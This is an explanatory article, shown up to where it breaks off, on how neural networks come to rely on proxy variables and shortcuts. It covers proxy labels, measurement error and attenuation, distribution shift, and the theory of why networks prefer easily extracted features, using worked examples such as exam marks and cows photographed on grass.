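# Proxy variables in neural-network models: how a network comes to rely on a stand-in for the quantity it was meant to measure

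## What is a proxy variable, and where does it enter a neural network?

Fisheries managers want to know how many fish are left in a stock, but often their only long record is the weight of fish that boats have landed. In *New developments in the analysis of catch time series*, Froese, Winker and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to classify, from the shape of a stock's catch history alone, whether the remaining stock is above or below the level that supports the largest sustainable catch. Landings depend on how many fish there are, but also on fishing rules and the prices of fish and fuel, according to the University of Washington's *Using amount of fish caught as measure of fisheries health is misleading* (2013).

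In the fishery, catch is a proxy variable, or proxy. A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for another quantity because the two are correlated, meaning that they tend to change together. The target quantity is what the designers want to know, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Here it is the biomass of the stock, the total weight of the living fish. Scientists have long used proxies, such as the width of tree rings for past climates and gross domestic product per head for living standards. A neural network complicates the practice because it can find proxies on its own, and its designers may not know which ones it has found.

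### How a network learns and how designers score it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its designers start with a collection of recorded cases, each of which pairs an input (the features of one catch history, the pixels of one photograph) with a label, the output the network should produce for that input. The training program runs an input through the network and computes a penalty that grows with the gap between the output and the label. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the penalty, and repeats this process over the whole collection many times. The cases the network learns from are its training data, and the cases it processes in use are its deployment data.

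A large network can achieve a small penalty on the training data simply by memorising its cases, so designers keep some of the recorded cases out of training and score the finished network on those. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual practice of splitting the collection at random, so that the held-out cases follow the same distribution as the training cases, meaning the same kinds of case in about the same proportions. A good held-out score is then evidence that the network has learned a rule that carries over to new cases from the same source. But the score compares outputs with labels, and both the labels and the cases come from the collection that the designers happened to have.

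### Label, input and shortcut

A proxy can enter through the label. When designers cannot record the target quantity, they train the network to predict something they can record, called a proxy label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of graduation as a proxy for academic success and patients' return to hospital as a proxy for quality of care. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) mentions re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending and supervisors' reviews as a proxy for job performance. In each case, somebody chose the proxy and can explain the choice. But graduation also depends on money and family circumstances, so a network that predicts it well may have learned those influences too.

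A proxy input is a proxy that designers give the network so that it can infer the target quantity. Used-car buyers care about engine wear but can't see it, so they judge it by the mileage on the odometer. A network that estimates engine wear from mileage does the same. One network can have proxies as both inputs and labels, as in the fishery example. The input there was catch history, and the labels were biomass estimates that Froese and colleagues produced with another model, from catches and abundance data, and treated as true for training.

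A network can come to rely on a proxy that nobody chose. If most photographs of cows in a collection show them on grass, a network can label the photographs correctly by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Grass is a shortcut here, meaning an input feature that helps prediction in the training data but not in deployment. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it dropped to random guessing when the positions no longer matched the shapes, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position instead of appearance.

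Robots that follow instructions in ordinary language can have the same fault. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes robot controllers whose training data pair each task with an irrelevant visual cue, so a controller can identify the right task from the cue and ignore the instruction. The test combines the instruction for one task with the cue for another and measures how often the robot attempts the cue's task.

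Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the network's purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a network that uses the background of a picture to tell land birds from waterbirds. The background is a shortcut if the designers want the network to go by the bird's own characteristics, but not if they want it to go by habitat. The definition also depends on deployment, so even a declared input such as mileage or catch becomes a shortcut if its connection with the target quantity no longer holds when the network is used.

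### Measurement error, confounders and coincidences

Random measurement error is scatter around the right quantity. A bathroom scale that reads a little high some mornings and a little low on others still measures weight, and averaging many readings gives a value close to the true one. Lejeune, in the econometrics lecture notes *Regression analysis with cross-sectional data*, distinguishes this kind of error from the use of a proxy. An IQ score that stands in for a worker's ability is a proxy, while a recorded value that equals the true value plus an error is a mismeasured variable. Random error in the outcome makes the estimated relationship less precise but leaves it right on average. Random error in an explanatory variable is more harmful because it flattens the estimated slope. In the simplest case, with one explanatory variable whose error varies as much as the true quantity does, the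 estimated slope is half the true one.

A proxy is a different quantity from the target and has its own causes, so it can be consistently too high or too low for a whole group of cases. Medical spending, for example, understates the need of people who cannot get to a doctor, and adding more records of the same kind repeats the error. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts it, "A poor target variable cannot be ironed out with additional data." *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) similarly argues that variation in a score computed from text should come from the concept researchers mean to measure, not from topic, style or length. The distinction between a proxy and a measurement with error is not always clear. Self-reported figures are nominally measurements of the right quantity, but people's errors may well depend on the true value.

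A confounder is a common cause of two variables. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which correlate because both follow the phase of the moon, although changing the tide would not directly change the brightness. The phase of the moon is the confounder, and the height of the tide could serve as a proxy for the brightness. In image collections, the confounder may be the photograph's location. *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift* (2024) notes that wolves appear against snow more often than huskies do, because location affects both the background and the animal. A network that identifies wolves by the snow is using a shortcut, and the location explains why it works. Many authors use "confounder" and "shortcut" interchangeably, which obscures this difference and the possibility that a proxy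 stands in for an unrecorded confounder. *Proxy variables and nonparametric identification of causal effects* (2016) analyses that use of proxies in studies of cause and effect.

Some correlations have no common cause and exist only in one collection of data. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) divides correlations that do not imply causation into those that an outside variable explains and those that are coincidental. The way data is collected can also create a correlation by accident. In an example from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, all the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature and none of the land-bird pictures do. A new collection would probably break that link, but most of its waterbirds would still be on water. A declared proxy should have a reason behind its correlation, as catch does, since boats take the catch out of the stock.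 Training does not require such a reason, so both the signature and the water can become shortcuts.

### Why designers use proxies at all

Many target quantities are impossible to record. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they turn concepts such as the "authenticity" of a student's writing or the "healthcare need" of a patient into something a model can predict. According to measurement theory, analysts should define the concept first and then collect data to fit it, but the interviewees worked largely from existing data. They weighed a candidate label's validity against its simplicity, its portability, the resources it required and how well a model could predict it, and they sometimes swapped one candidate for another when the first fell short on one of these criteria. Swapping labels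 to improve predictability favours outcomes that are easy to predict, which need not be the ones closest to the target quantity. Fifteen interviews in two sectors do not establish how strong this effect is in general.

Other target quantities can be measured, but doing so is expensive. In a debate reported by the University of Washington, Daniel Pauly, a fisheries scientist at the University of British Columbia, said an expert assessment costs from about US$50,000 to millions of dollars per fish stock. He argued that where only catch data exist, researchers should use them, "at least tentatively". Some quantities become known too late to be useful. It may take years to learn what a newly listed company was worth, while its share price is available on the first day. In all these situations, the realistic alternative to a proxy is often no estimate at all, which is a fair argument for using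 one if somebody can notice when it stops working.

### What a held-out score leaves open

The held-out score does not provide that notice. In their work on proxy labels, Guerdan and colleagues divide the making of a predictive model into a measurement step, in which designers choose which recorded information will represent the target quantity, and a prediction step, in which they train a model to predict that information. Held-out cases test only the prediction step. If a network predicts new patients' medical spending to the dollar, its score is perfect even if spending reflects need poorly or stops reflecting it. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues devised, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy without error to identify the concerns that a better held-out score will not remove.

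With a shortcut, the labels may be entirely correct, and the problem is where the test cases come from. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) examines networks that infer a person's emotion from electrical recordings of the brain made while the person watches a video. Each video has one fixed emotion label, so a network can score well just by recognising the video. Testing on people outside the training data does not solve the problem, because they watched the same videos.

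Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, measured how misleading such a score can be. Their models use numerical features of a mathematical problem to predict which of two search algorithms will do better on it. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so the researchers stretched and squeezed the values without changing their order, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model with all the features accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the outcome on ordinary test problems, but only 23 per cent on the altered ones. A model restricted to features that the alteration cannot affect accounted for 45 per cent on both. Choosing between the two models by their scores on ordinary problems would therefore have meant picking the one that does worse on the altered problems.

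Deployment data can differ from training data in ways that need different checks. An input shift is a difference between the input distributions in training and deployment. This happens if designers train the engine-wear network on family cars and a dealer then applies it to retired taxis with three times the mileage. A relationship shift is a change in how the proxy relates to the target quantity, and it can occur while the inputs look the same. Suppose hybrids, whose petrol engines are off for part of many journeys, replace conventional cars on the dealer's lot. The distribution of odometer readings may be unchanged, but a given reading now corresponds to less engine wear. If mileage is the network's only input, comparing old and new inputs will reveal the change to taxis but not the change to hybrids.

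To find a relationship shift, designers need reference measurements, a small set of cases in which the target quantity itself has been measured and can be compared with the proxy. A mechanic might open a few dozen engines, or a research vessel might survey a few of the stocks. *proxymate* (2026) describes a tool used at Meta that relies on such comparisons between a proxy and the outcome it replaces. The paper warns that a proxy can correlate strongly with the outcome and still give systematically biased estimates, so a high correlation among the reference measurements does not show that the proxy is reliable. The tool also checks whether the sample represents the population of interest, since a mechanic who opened only failed engines would learn little about the rest.

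## When does a proxy give the right answer, and when does it fail?

The harm from a relationship shift depends on how the proxy's error changes, and a two-variable model is enough to calculate it. Suppose a college wants to know how well applicants understand mathematics but sees only their marks in one exam. Understanding is the target quantity, T, and the mark is the proxy, P. The measurement-error model writes the mark as P = T + e, where the error e is everything else that affects it, such as lucky questions or a bad night's sleep. In its classical form, the model assumes that e averages zero and is independent of T, so strong students are no luckier than weak ones. T and P are both differences from the average, so an average student has T = 0.

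The variance of a quantity is its mean squared distance from its average. Let var(T) = 1 and var(e) = 0.25. The college predicts each applicant's understanding by multiplying the mark by a fixed slope b, and the prediction misses by

T − bP = (1 − b)T − be.

Since T and e are independent, the mean squared error is (1 − b)² var(T) + b² var(e). A larger slope reduces the first term, which comes from understating real differences between students. It increases the second, which comes from treating luck as understanding. The sum is smallest at

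b = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e)).

Here the best slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Using the mark itself as the estimate would give 0.25, and estimating that every student is average would give 1. A student whose mark is two units above average has probably had some good luck, so the best estimate is 1.6 units above average. A college that admits only the students with the highest marks is therefore selecting partly for luck. If T and e follow normal distributions, no nonlinear rule has a lower mean squared error than this linear one.

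The shrinkage depends on the error being independent of the target. Distance causes wear in a car engine, and two engines with the same mileage differ in wear because of climate and servicing. If those influences are unrelated to mileage, the error is independent of the proxy instead, and the best slope is 1 once mileage is converted to units of wear. Statisticians call this Berkson error, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950.

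### Attenuation: a bias for some purposes only

Suppose each extra unit of understanding raises a student's later earnings by β. An economist who regresses earnings on marks will find a slope of about 0.8β. If she uses that slope to predict how much a tutoring scheme that raises understanding by one unit would increase earnings, her estimate will be about a fifth too low. This flattening of the slope is called attenuation. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives the factor as 1/(1 + (σₓ/σ_range)²), where σₓ is the standard deviation of the input's error and σ_range that of its true values. With 0.5 and 1, the factor is again 0.8. Sample size does not appear in the formula, so adding students would make the economist more confident in her estimate without correcting it. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) gives the same formula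 for studies whose inputs are outputs of machine-learning models, if the errors in those outputs are classical.

A college that wants to predict the earnings of next year's applicants from their marks alone should use a slope of 0.8β, which already allows for the luck in a mark. Whether this shrunken rule looks biased depends on how we group the students. Students whose true understanding is T = 2 have an average predicted understanding of 1.6, which is too low. But students whose predicted understanding is 1.6 do have an average true understanding of 1.6. Grouping by prediction is the relevant comparison for someone who has only the marks, while grouping by true understanding matters to someone searching for exceptional students.

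Statisticians have disagreed about whether to correct for attenuation in prediction. *MEBoost* (2017) recounts Buonaccorsi's argument against correcting when future predictions will also use the noisy variable. The argument holds for simple linear regression in large samples. But *MEBoost* is a method for choosing which inputs to include in a model, and in its simulations correction reduced prediction error even when the new inputs were noisy. Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, also predicted substantially better when they used knowledge of how the outcome relates to the true variable than when they fitted the outcome directly to the noisy one. Both results are consistent with the algebra. The shrunken rule is ideal for noisy inputs, but an analyst with limited data has to estimate it, and knowledge of the error can help.

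### What happens when the error changes

The slope of 0.8 is best only while marks are as noisy as they were when the college fitted it. Suppose the exam board cuts the paper to a quarter of its questions. Luck averages out less over fewer questions, so the noise variance rises fourfold, to 1. The old slope now gives an error of 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, while a refitted slope of 0.5 would give 0.50. The error has risen by 0.48, of which 0.30 comes from the poorer exam and 0.18 from using the outdated slope.

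Now suppose that the board keeps the full paper but makes it harder, so that every mark falls by one unit while understanding stays the same. Every prediction then falls by 0.8, which raises the mean squared error by 0.64, to 0.84. This error is larger than the shorter exam's, even though the correlation between marks and understanding is still 0.89, compared with 0.71 for the shorter exam. A constant shift doesn't change the correlation or the order of the students, so it is harmless for ranking them, but it is very harmful for judging them against a fixed standard.

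| Change after the college fits its rule | Error with the old rule, 0.8P | Best new rule | Error with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.8P | 0.20 |
| Noise variance rises to 1 | 0.68 | 0.5P | 0.50 |
| Every mark falls by 1, understanding unchanged | 0.84 | 0.8(P + 1) | 0.20 |
| Understanding falls by 1, exam unchanged | 0.24 | 0.8P − 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Variance of understanding rises to 4, exam unchanged | 0.32 | 0.94P | 0.24 |
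| Noise disappears | 0.04 | P | 0 |

Even if the exam stays the same, the old rule may stop being the best one, because the students can change. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) studies prediction under the assumption that, for a given true outcome and context, proxy readings have the same distribution in every population. If only the mix of contexts changes, say because more applicants come from one type of school, a rule that uses both the context and the mark remains valid. If students in the same type of school now understand less or differ more from one another, the meaning of a given mark changes. In the example, these changes in the students harm the predictions much less than the changes in the exam do.

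### Predictors measured differently in research and in practice

Medical prediction models often face this problem. Research teams may average several blood-pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a clinic takes one with whatever time and device it has. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) simulated the consequences for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For each of 432 scenarios, the researchers fitted a model to 2,000 simulated patients and tested it on another 2,000, repeating the test 10,000 times. The scenarios varied the noise in the predictor, added a constant to it or changed how strongly it rose with the true value.

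They scored discrimination and calibration separately. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients. The c-statistic measures it as the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. The table gives the results for models with one predictor when only the noise changed, averaged over several noise levels.

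| Predictor in the test data | c-statistic where fitted | c-statistic where tested | Median calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| As noisy as before | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| Noisier | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| Less noisy | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

With more precise readings, the model ranked patients better but its probabilities became less accurate, because a slope fitted to noisy readings is too shallow for precise ones. With noisier readings, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome rose from 0.204 to 0.257. About half the patients had the outcome, and assigning everyone a probability of one half would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the model. The model still ranked patients better than chance. Adding a constant to every reading left the ranking unchanged but made the model overestimate risk throughout.

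In a separate simulation of a million patients, Luijken and colleagues confirmed that noise alone does not spoil calibration: when they refitted the model to the noisy readings, its calibration slope was 1 at every noise level. They also considered errors that differ between patients with and without the outcome. Doctors who know that a model uses body weight may weigh the patients they are worried about and rely on the others' own reports. In one such scenario, measurements in the original data were less precise for patients with the outcome than for the rest. When measurements in the test data were equally precise for everyone, the c-statistic rose from 0.655 to 0.707, but the calibration slope was 1.86.

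Their advice is to fit a model to measurements like those it will receive in use, even if more careful ones are available. This is sound for prediction, though it conflicts with the usual instinct to collect the cleanest data. The evidence comes from simulations with one or two predictors, however, so it shows the direction of the effects better than their size in a real clinic. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, later proposed a way to estimate how an expected measurement difference would affect a model's performance before the model goes into use, with the measurement of body mass index in a model of diabetes risk as their example.

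### Neural networks and other non-linear models

A neural network cannot restore information that noise has removed, even though it can fit far more complicated relationships than a straight line. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a network with more than 4,000 weights on 1,000 examples of the rule y = 2x, after adding random noise to x. When the noise had the same standard deviation as x, the network's predictions rose with the true values at about half the correct rate. When x varied three times as much as the noise, they rose at about 0.9 of the correct rate. Linear regression gave the same results. Penalising large weights, a common remedy for memorisation, made no difference.

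Ting's correction treats the true value of each training input as an unknown and estimates it along with the network's weights. The training penalty combines the error in the predicted output with the distance between each estimated input and its recorded value. In the same test, this correction brought the rate back to about 1. The method requires the error variances of both inputs and outputs. Understating the input error variance leaves some of the attenuation in place, while overstating it can overcorrect.

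Ting judged the correction by whether predictions rose at the right rate with the true values, a criterion that can mislead a designer who wants the smallest squared error. In the exam example with a noise variance of 1, raising the slope from 0.5 to 1 removes the attenuation but doubles the squared error from 0.50 to 1.00. An astronomer may have good reason to accept the larger error. In one of Ting's tests on simulated starlight, an ordinary network would predict a metallicity of about −1.5 for a star whose true value is −2, a very low content of heavy elements, so a search for such rare stars could miss it.

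When the relationship is curved, noise also smooths the curve. Suppose a network predicts whether a student's understanding is above average. The true answer jumps from no to yes at T = 0, but the probability given the mark rises gradually. With normal distributions and a noise variance of 0.25, a student whose mark is one unit above average has a 96 per cent chance of having above-average understanding. After the switch to the shorter exam, the chance for the same mark is only 76 per cent, but a network trained on the old exam will still output 96 per cent. Ting adds that noise does more damage in polynomial relationships as the degree rises, and that for a term of degree n, the effective signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of at least n.

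More proxies can reduce the problem if their errors are independent. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) shows that a regression on two such proxies weights them in inverse proportion to their error variances. If the college adds a second exam with a noise variance of 1, the best weights are 0.67 for the first exam and 0.17 for the second, and the error falls from 0.20 to 0.17. But the weights reflect noise levels in the training data. If the first exam later becomes as noisy as the second, the old weights give an error of 0.50, while refitted weights would give 0.33.

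Two networks can also score equally well while relying on different combinations of inputs. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) describes models trained to estimate temperature from different subsets of sensors. The models were equally accurate in standard tests, but their estimates diverged systematically on data from a different period. A designer who trained only one of them would have had no sign that its estimates depended on the choice of sensors.

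### When the proxy is the label

So far the proxy has been an input. Now suppose that nobody has measured understanding, and the college trains a network to predict exam marks from the rest of an application, X. A network trained to minimise squared error approaches, with enough data and capacity, the average label among cases with the same inputs. Statisticians write this average as E[P|X], and it splits into two parts:

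E[P|X] = E[T|X] + E[P − T|X].

The first part is the average understanding of students with those inputs, which is what the college wants. The second is the average error in their marks. If the error is only luck, the second part is zero for every kind of student, and the luck averages out with more data.

But suppose half the applicants have had coaching in exam technique, which adds 0.5 to their marks and nothing to their understanding. If the application records coaching, the network will learn to add 0.5 for it, and more data will only make it estimate that 0.5 more precisely. Its held-out score against marks is as good as any network's can be. But adding the 0.5 raises its mean squared error against understanding by 0.25 among coached applicants and by 0.125 over all applicants. Deleting the coaching field may not help. If coaching is more common in some postcodes and the application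 includes an address, the average boost from coaching still varies by postcode, and the network will learn to add it.

A network can learn labelling errors even when most of the labels are correct. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that such errors can bias later analysis even when more than 90 per cent of the labels are right. Suppose a program labels 95 per cent of essays correctly, and all its mistakes are in the 10 per cent of essays written by students in a second language. Half of that group's labels are then wrong, and a network that can recognise the group will learn the mistakes.

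### Why the inputs and the proxy cannot settle the matter

The college cannot determine the effect of coaching from applications and marks alone. Coached students may score 0.5 higher because they understand more, or because coaching raises marks without raising understanding. Both explanations produce the same records, so the college cannot tell them apart by collecting more records. This is an identification problem, meaning that more than one value of the unknown quantity fits everything the analyst can observe. Noise in the marks causes the same problem. If the marks have a variance of 1.25, understanding could account for 1 and luck for 0.25, or the reverse. The right slope would be 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

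Observing a later outcome such as earnings may still not be enough. Jiang and Ma note that in the standard linear model with normal errors, the data cannot determine the relationship between the noisy input and the outcome if the error variances of both are unknown. They suggest collecting repeated measurements. If every student sits two equivalent exams, understanding cancels out of the difference between the marks, and the variance of that difference is twice the noise variance. But the effect of coaching also cancels, so repeated exams can be used to estimate only the random error, not the systematic error from coaching.

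The same ambiguity arises in deployment. Suppose next year's marks are one unit lower on average. Adding one to each mark brings the error back to 0.20 if the exam was harder, but raises it from 0.24 to 1.20 if the students understand less. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates pairs of changes that leave the recorded inputs with identical distributions. Under one change in each pair, the model does better with a certain input. Under the other, it does better without that input if the change is large. The paper's method chooses inputs according to their distribution, so it makes the same choices under both changes, and its error falls between those of always keeping the input and always dropping it.

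Some methods replace the missing measurements with assumptions. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) uses additional proxies that the source of the bias does not affect. For the college, these might be coursework marks that coaching in exam technique could not improve. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* combines at least three imperfect labels, which may come from different language models. These methods can be useful, but the college cannot tell from the marks alone whether coursework is free of the bias, and language models that share a misreading would agree on the wrong label.

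The college could check its marks against a reference measurement by giving a sample of coached and uncoached applicants a long oral examination. The average gap between the marks and the oral results in each group estimates E[P − T|X], and the sample size needed depends on the smallest gap that would matter. Estimates from one year may not hold for the next year's exam. *proxymate* therefore treats the quality of a proxy's measurements and its transfer to a new domain as separate things to validate.

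## Why does a network learn a proxy when the intended signal is also in the data?

Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and no other animal does. A network can then reach the same training loss (the average penalty over the training data) by detecting cows, grass or a mixture of the two. These different networks can also score equally well on held-out photographs with the same pattern. Researchers call this underspecification because the data and the loss don't determine which of many possible networks training will produce.

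Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, treat each setting of a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The points with zero training loss form a surface. In the problems they consider, one region of this surface contains networks that rely on a shortcut, and another contains networks that use the intended features. Training ends on or near the surface, but the loss alone does not determine where.

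### A formal definition of a shortcut

Tanaka and colleagues define a shortcut through conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who knows the third, either of the two gives no further information about the other. The definition splits a network's input into a core part, z_core, and a spurious part, z_spurious. With y as the quantity to predict, it requires

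P(y | z_core, z_spurious) ≠ P(y | z_core) in the training data, and

P(y | z_core, z_spurious) = P(y | z_core) in the deployment data.

The proxy adds information about the answer during training but none in deployment. Suppose half the training photographs show cows, and many photographs are blurred, so the animal's outline suggests the right answer in only 90 per cent of the full set. Grass also gives the right answer in 90 per cent, and its errors are unrelated to those of the outline. When both suggest a cow, the probability of a cow is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent. If cows and other animals are equally likely to stand on grass in deployment, the probability falls to 90 per cent. A network that combines grass with the outline has therefore learned the best rule for its training data, but that rule is wrong in deployment.

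The definition leaves out an important case, in which the core part completely determines the answer. No other feature can then add information, so none counts as spurious. Yet the small network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons relied on position, although shape alone determined every label. Position could add no information beyond shape, so extra information cannot explain why the network used it.

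### Predictivity and availability

Whether a network learns a proxy also depends on how easily it can extract each feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract and use it). The researchers generated artificial data from two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, each of which tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. Predictivity was the probability that a number's sign matched the class. They embedded both numbers in an input with 100 dimensions. To make a feature more available, they multiplied it by a larger factor. To make it less available, they first passed it through extra non-linear layers.

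Some reliance on the shortcut was justified, because the two numbers were correlated and each carried some information. The researchers therefore compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data and counted only the excess reliance as bias. When the shortcut matched the core feature's predictivity of 0.9 but was more available, the networks relied on it too much. When the shortcut's factor was 64 times that of the core feature, they relied on it too much even at a predictivity of 0.85, and networks with more layers had a larger bias. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but one hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce a bias.

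Size has the same effect in pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. The network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive than the smaller shape's. This may be why networks so often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

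They tested that idea on Waterbirds, a collection of images made by pasting photographs of land birds and waterbirds onto pictures of land and water. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy rose again when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour. This is good evidence that availability is a cause, because they changed it directly.

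Hermann and colleagues also proved a result about the trade-off between a feature's predictivity and the factor a that multiplies it. In a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Here μ is the distance of the feature's class averages from zero, which rises with predictivity. In the paper's conversion, predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to μ values of 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature has the larger product once its factor is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a small training step on one case changes the network's output for another. In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, which makes the mathematics tractable. The proof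 also assumes that the data lie close to their class averages and replaces the kernel with a quadratic approximation, so it gives the direction of the effect more reliably than the size.

### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues described another part of the mechanism in 2021 and named it gradient starvation. The gradient determines how far each training step moves each weight. An easy feature can reduce the loss so much that little gradient remains for learning a harder one. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) lists this effect among the early theoretical explanations of shortcuts.

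A model with two weights is enough to see it. Let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for any other animal. The grass feature is 3y and the shape feature is y, so both indicate the label perfectly, but the grass signal is three times as strong. The network multiplies them by the weights w_grass and w_shape and adds the results. Multiplying this output by y gives the margin,

m = 3w_grass + w_shape,

which is positive when the answer is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slopes are

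∂L/∂w_grass = −3/(1 + eᵐ) and ∂L/∂w_shape = −1/(1 + eᵐ).

Both slopes contain the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. It starts at one half, when both weights are zero. The grass weight grows three times as fast as the shape weight, and each unit of it adds three times as much to the margin, so grass supplies nine tenths of the margin throughout training. By the time the margin reaches 3, the factor has fallen to 0.05 and both weights have almost stopped growing. The network now assigns the right answer a probability of 95 per cent, but 2.7 of the margin comes from grass and only 0.3 from shape. For a cow on a background with no grass signal either way, that probability drops to 57 per cent, and on a background that appeared only with other animals in the training data, it drops to 8 per cent.

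Without the grass signal in the training data, the network has to learn from shape alone and needs ten times as many small steps to reach a margin of 3. If the original network trains for that many steps, its total margin rises to 5.4, but shape contributes only 0.54. The grass signal has therefore reduced what the network learns about shape by more than four fifths. Further training does not correct the imbalance, because the two contributions grow in the same proportion.

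Training examples in which the proxy is misleading can reduce the network's reliance on it. A photograph of a cow with no grass, against a background typical of other animals, has a margin of −3w_grass + w_shape, so its loss rises as the grass weight grows. The photograph continues to produce a large gradient, which reduces the grass weight and increases the shape weight. The size of this correction depends on how many such examples the data contain.

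### How the number of exceptions changes the outcome

Truong and Truong added coloured borders to the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each class its own colour. Each training photograph had its class's colour with a set probability, which they varied, and otherwise one of the other nine colours at random. They trained a network with six convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and tested it on photographs without borders.

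| Probability of the class's own border colour | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 10.2% |

The final accuracy is what guessing among ten classes would give, although the objects were clearly visible in every training photograph. The drop from 0.95 to 1.0 is also much larger than the others. At 0.95, about 2,500 of the 50,000 training photographs have the wrong border colour, and a network that uses only the border misclassifies them. At 1.0 there are no such photographs, so the loss does not favour the objects over the border. A few exceptions can make a large difference, but the network at 0.95 was still about 20 percentage points less accurate than the one at 0.5.

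### The uncertain part played by weight decay

Weight decay is a common training setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Truong and Truong argue that it can move a network from a shortcut to the intended features. In their account, a shortcut concentrates the prediction in a few strong signals and so requires large weights, while the intended features spread it over many small ones. The network finds the shortcut first, and weight decay then slowly makes it give way. They derive a delay proportional to

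(1/ηλ) log(V_shortcut / V_structured),

where η is the size of the training steps, λ is the strength of the decay, and each V is the sum of the squared weights in one kind of solution. Weak decay should leave the shortcut in place, moderate decay should remove it after a delay, and strong decay should prevent learning.

Their results support this only in part. When the border colour was right 95 per cent of the time, the six-layer network scored 58 to 69 per cent on images without borders under weak decay, 55 to 58 per cent under moderate decay and 26 to 44 per cent under strong decay. Weak decay should have preserved the shortcut, but the network did at least as well with it as with moderate decay, and the delay did not follow the formula. ResNet-18 came closer to the prediction. With batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages over a group of cases,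 its accuracy was 73.9 per cent under weak decay, 78.1 per cent under moderate and 74.7 per cent under strong, each from a single run. On Waterbirds, the six-layer network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background stayed between 7 and 10 per cent at every strength of decay.

The theory also has a gap. The proof calculates how long the weights take to shrink to the size of the structured solution, but weights can shrink without the network changing the features it uses. In a version of ResNet-18 with a different kind of normalisation, the sum of squared weights fell by 67 per cent, about as much as with batch normalisation, yet accuracy was only 50.5 per cent. The paper is also inconsistent about a basic point, which is whether shortcut solutions have larger or smaller weights than structured ones. Its main assumption is that they have larger weights, but in part of its explanation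 of why training finds them first, they have smaller ones. The border experiment is useful evidence about exceptions whether or not this theory is right.

### Why the majority of cases dominates

A shortcut can also dominate simply because it holds in most of the training data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses this with the neural tangent kernel of a linear network, treating the data as a set of round clusters. In Waterbirds, the large clusters would be waterbirds on water and land birds on land, and the small ones would be the birds on the wrong background. The kernel splits the network's output into independent components, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. The remaining error in a component falls as e^(−ηλt), where λ is now the eigenvalue and t is training time.

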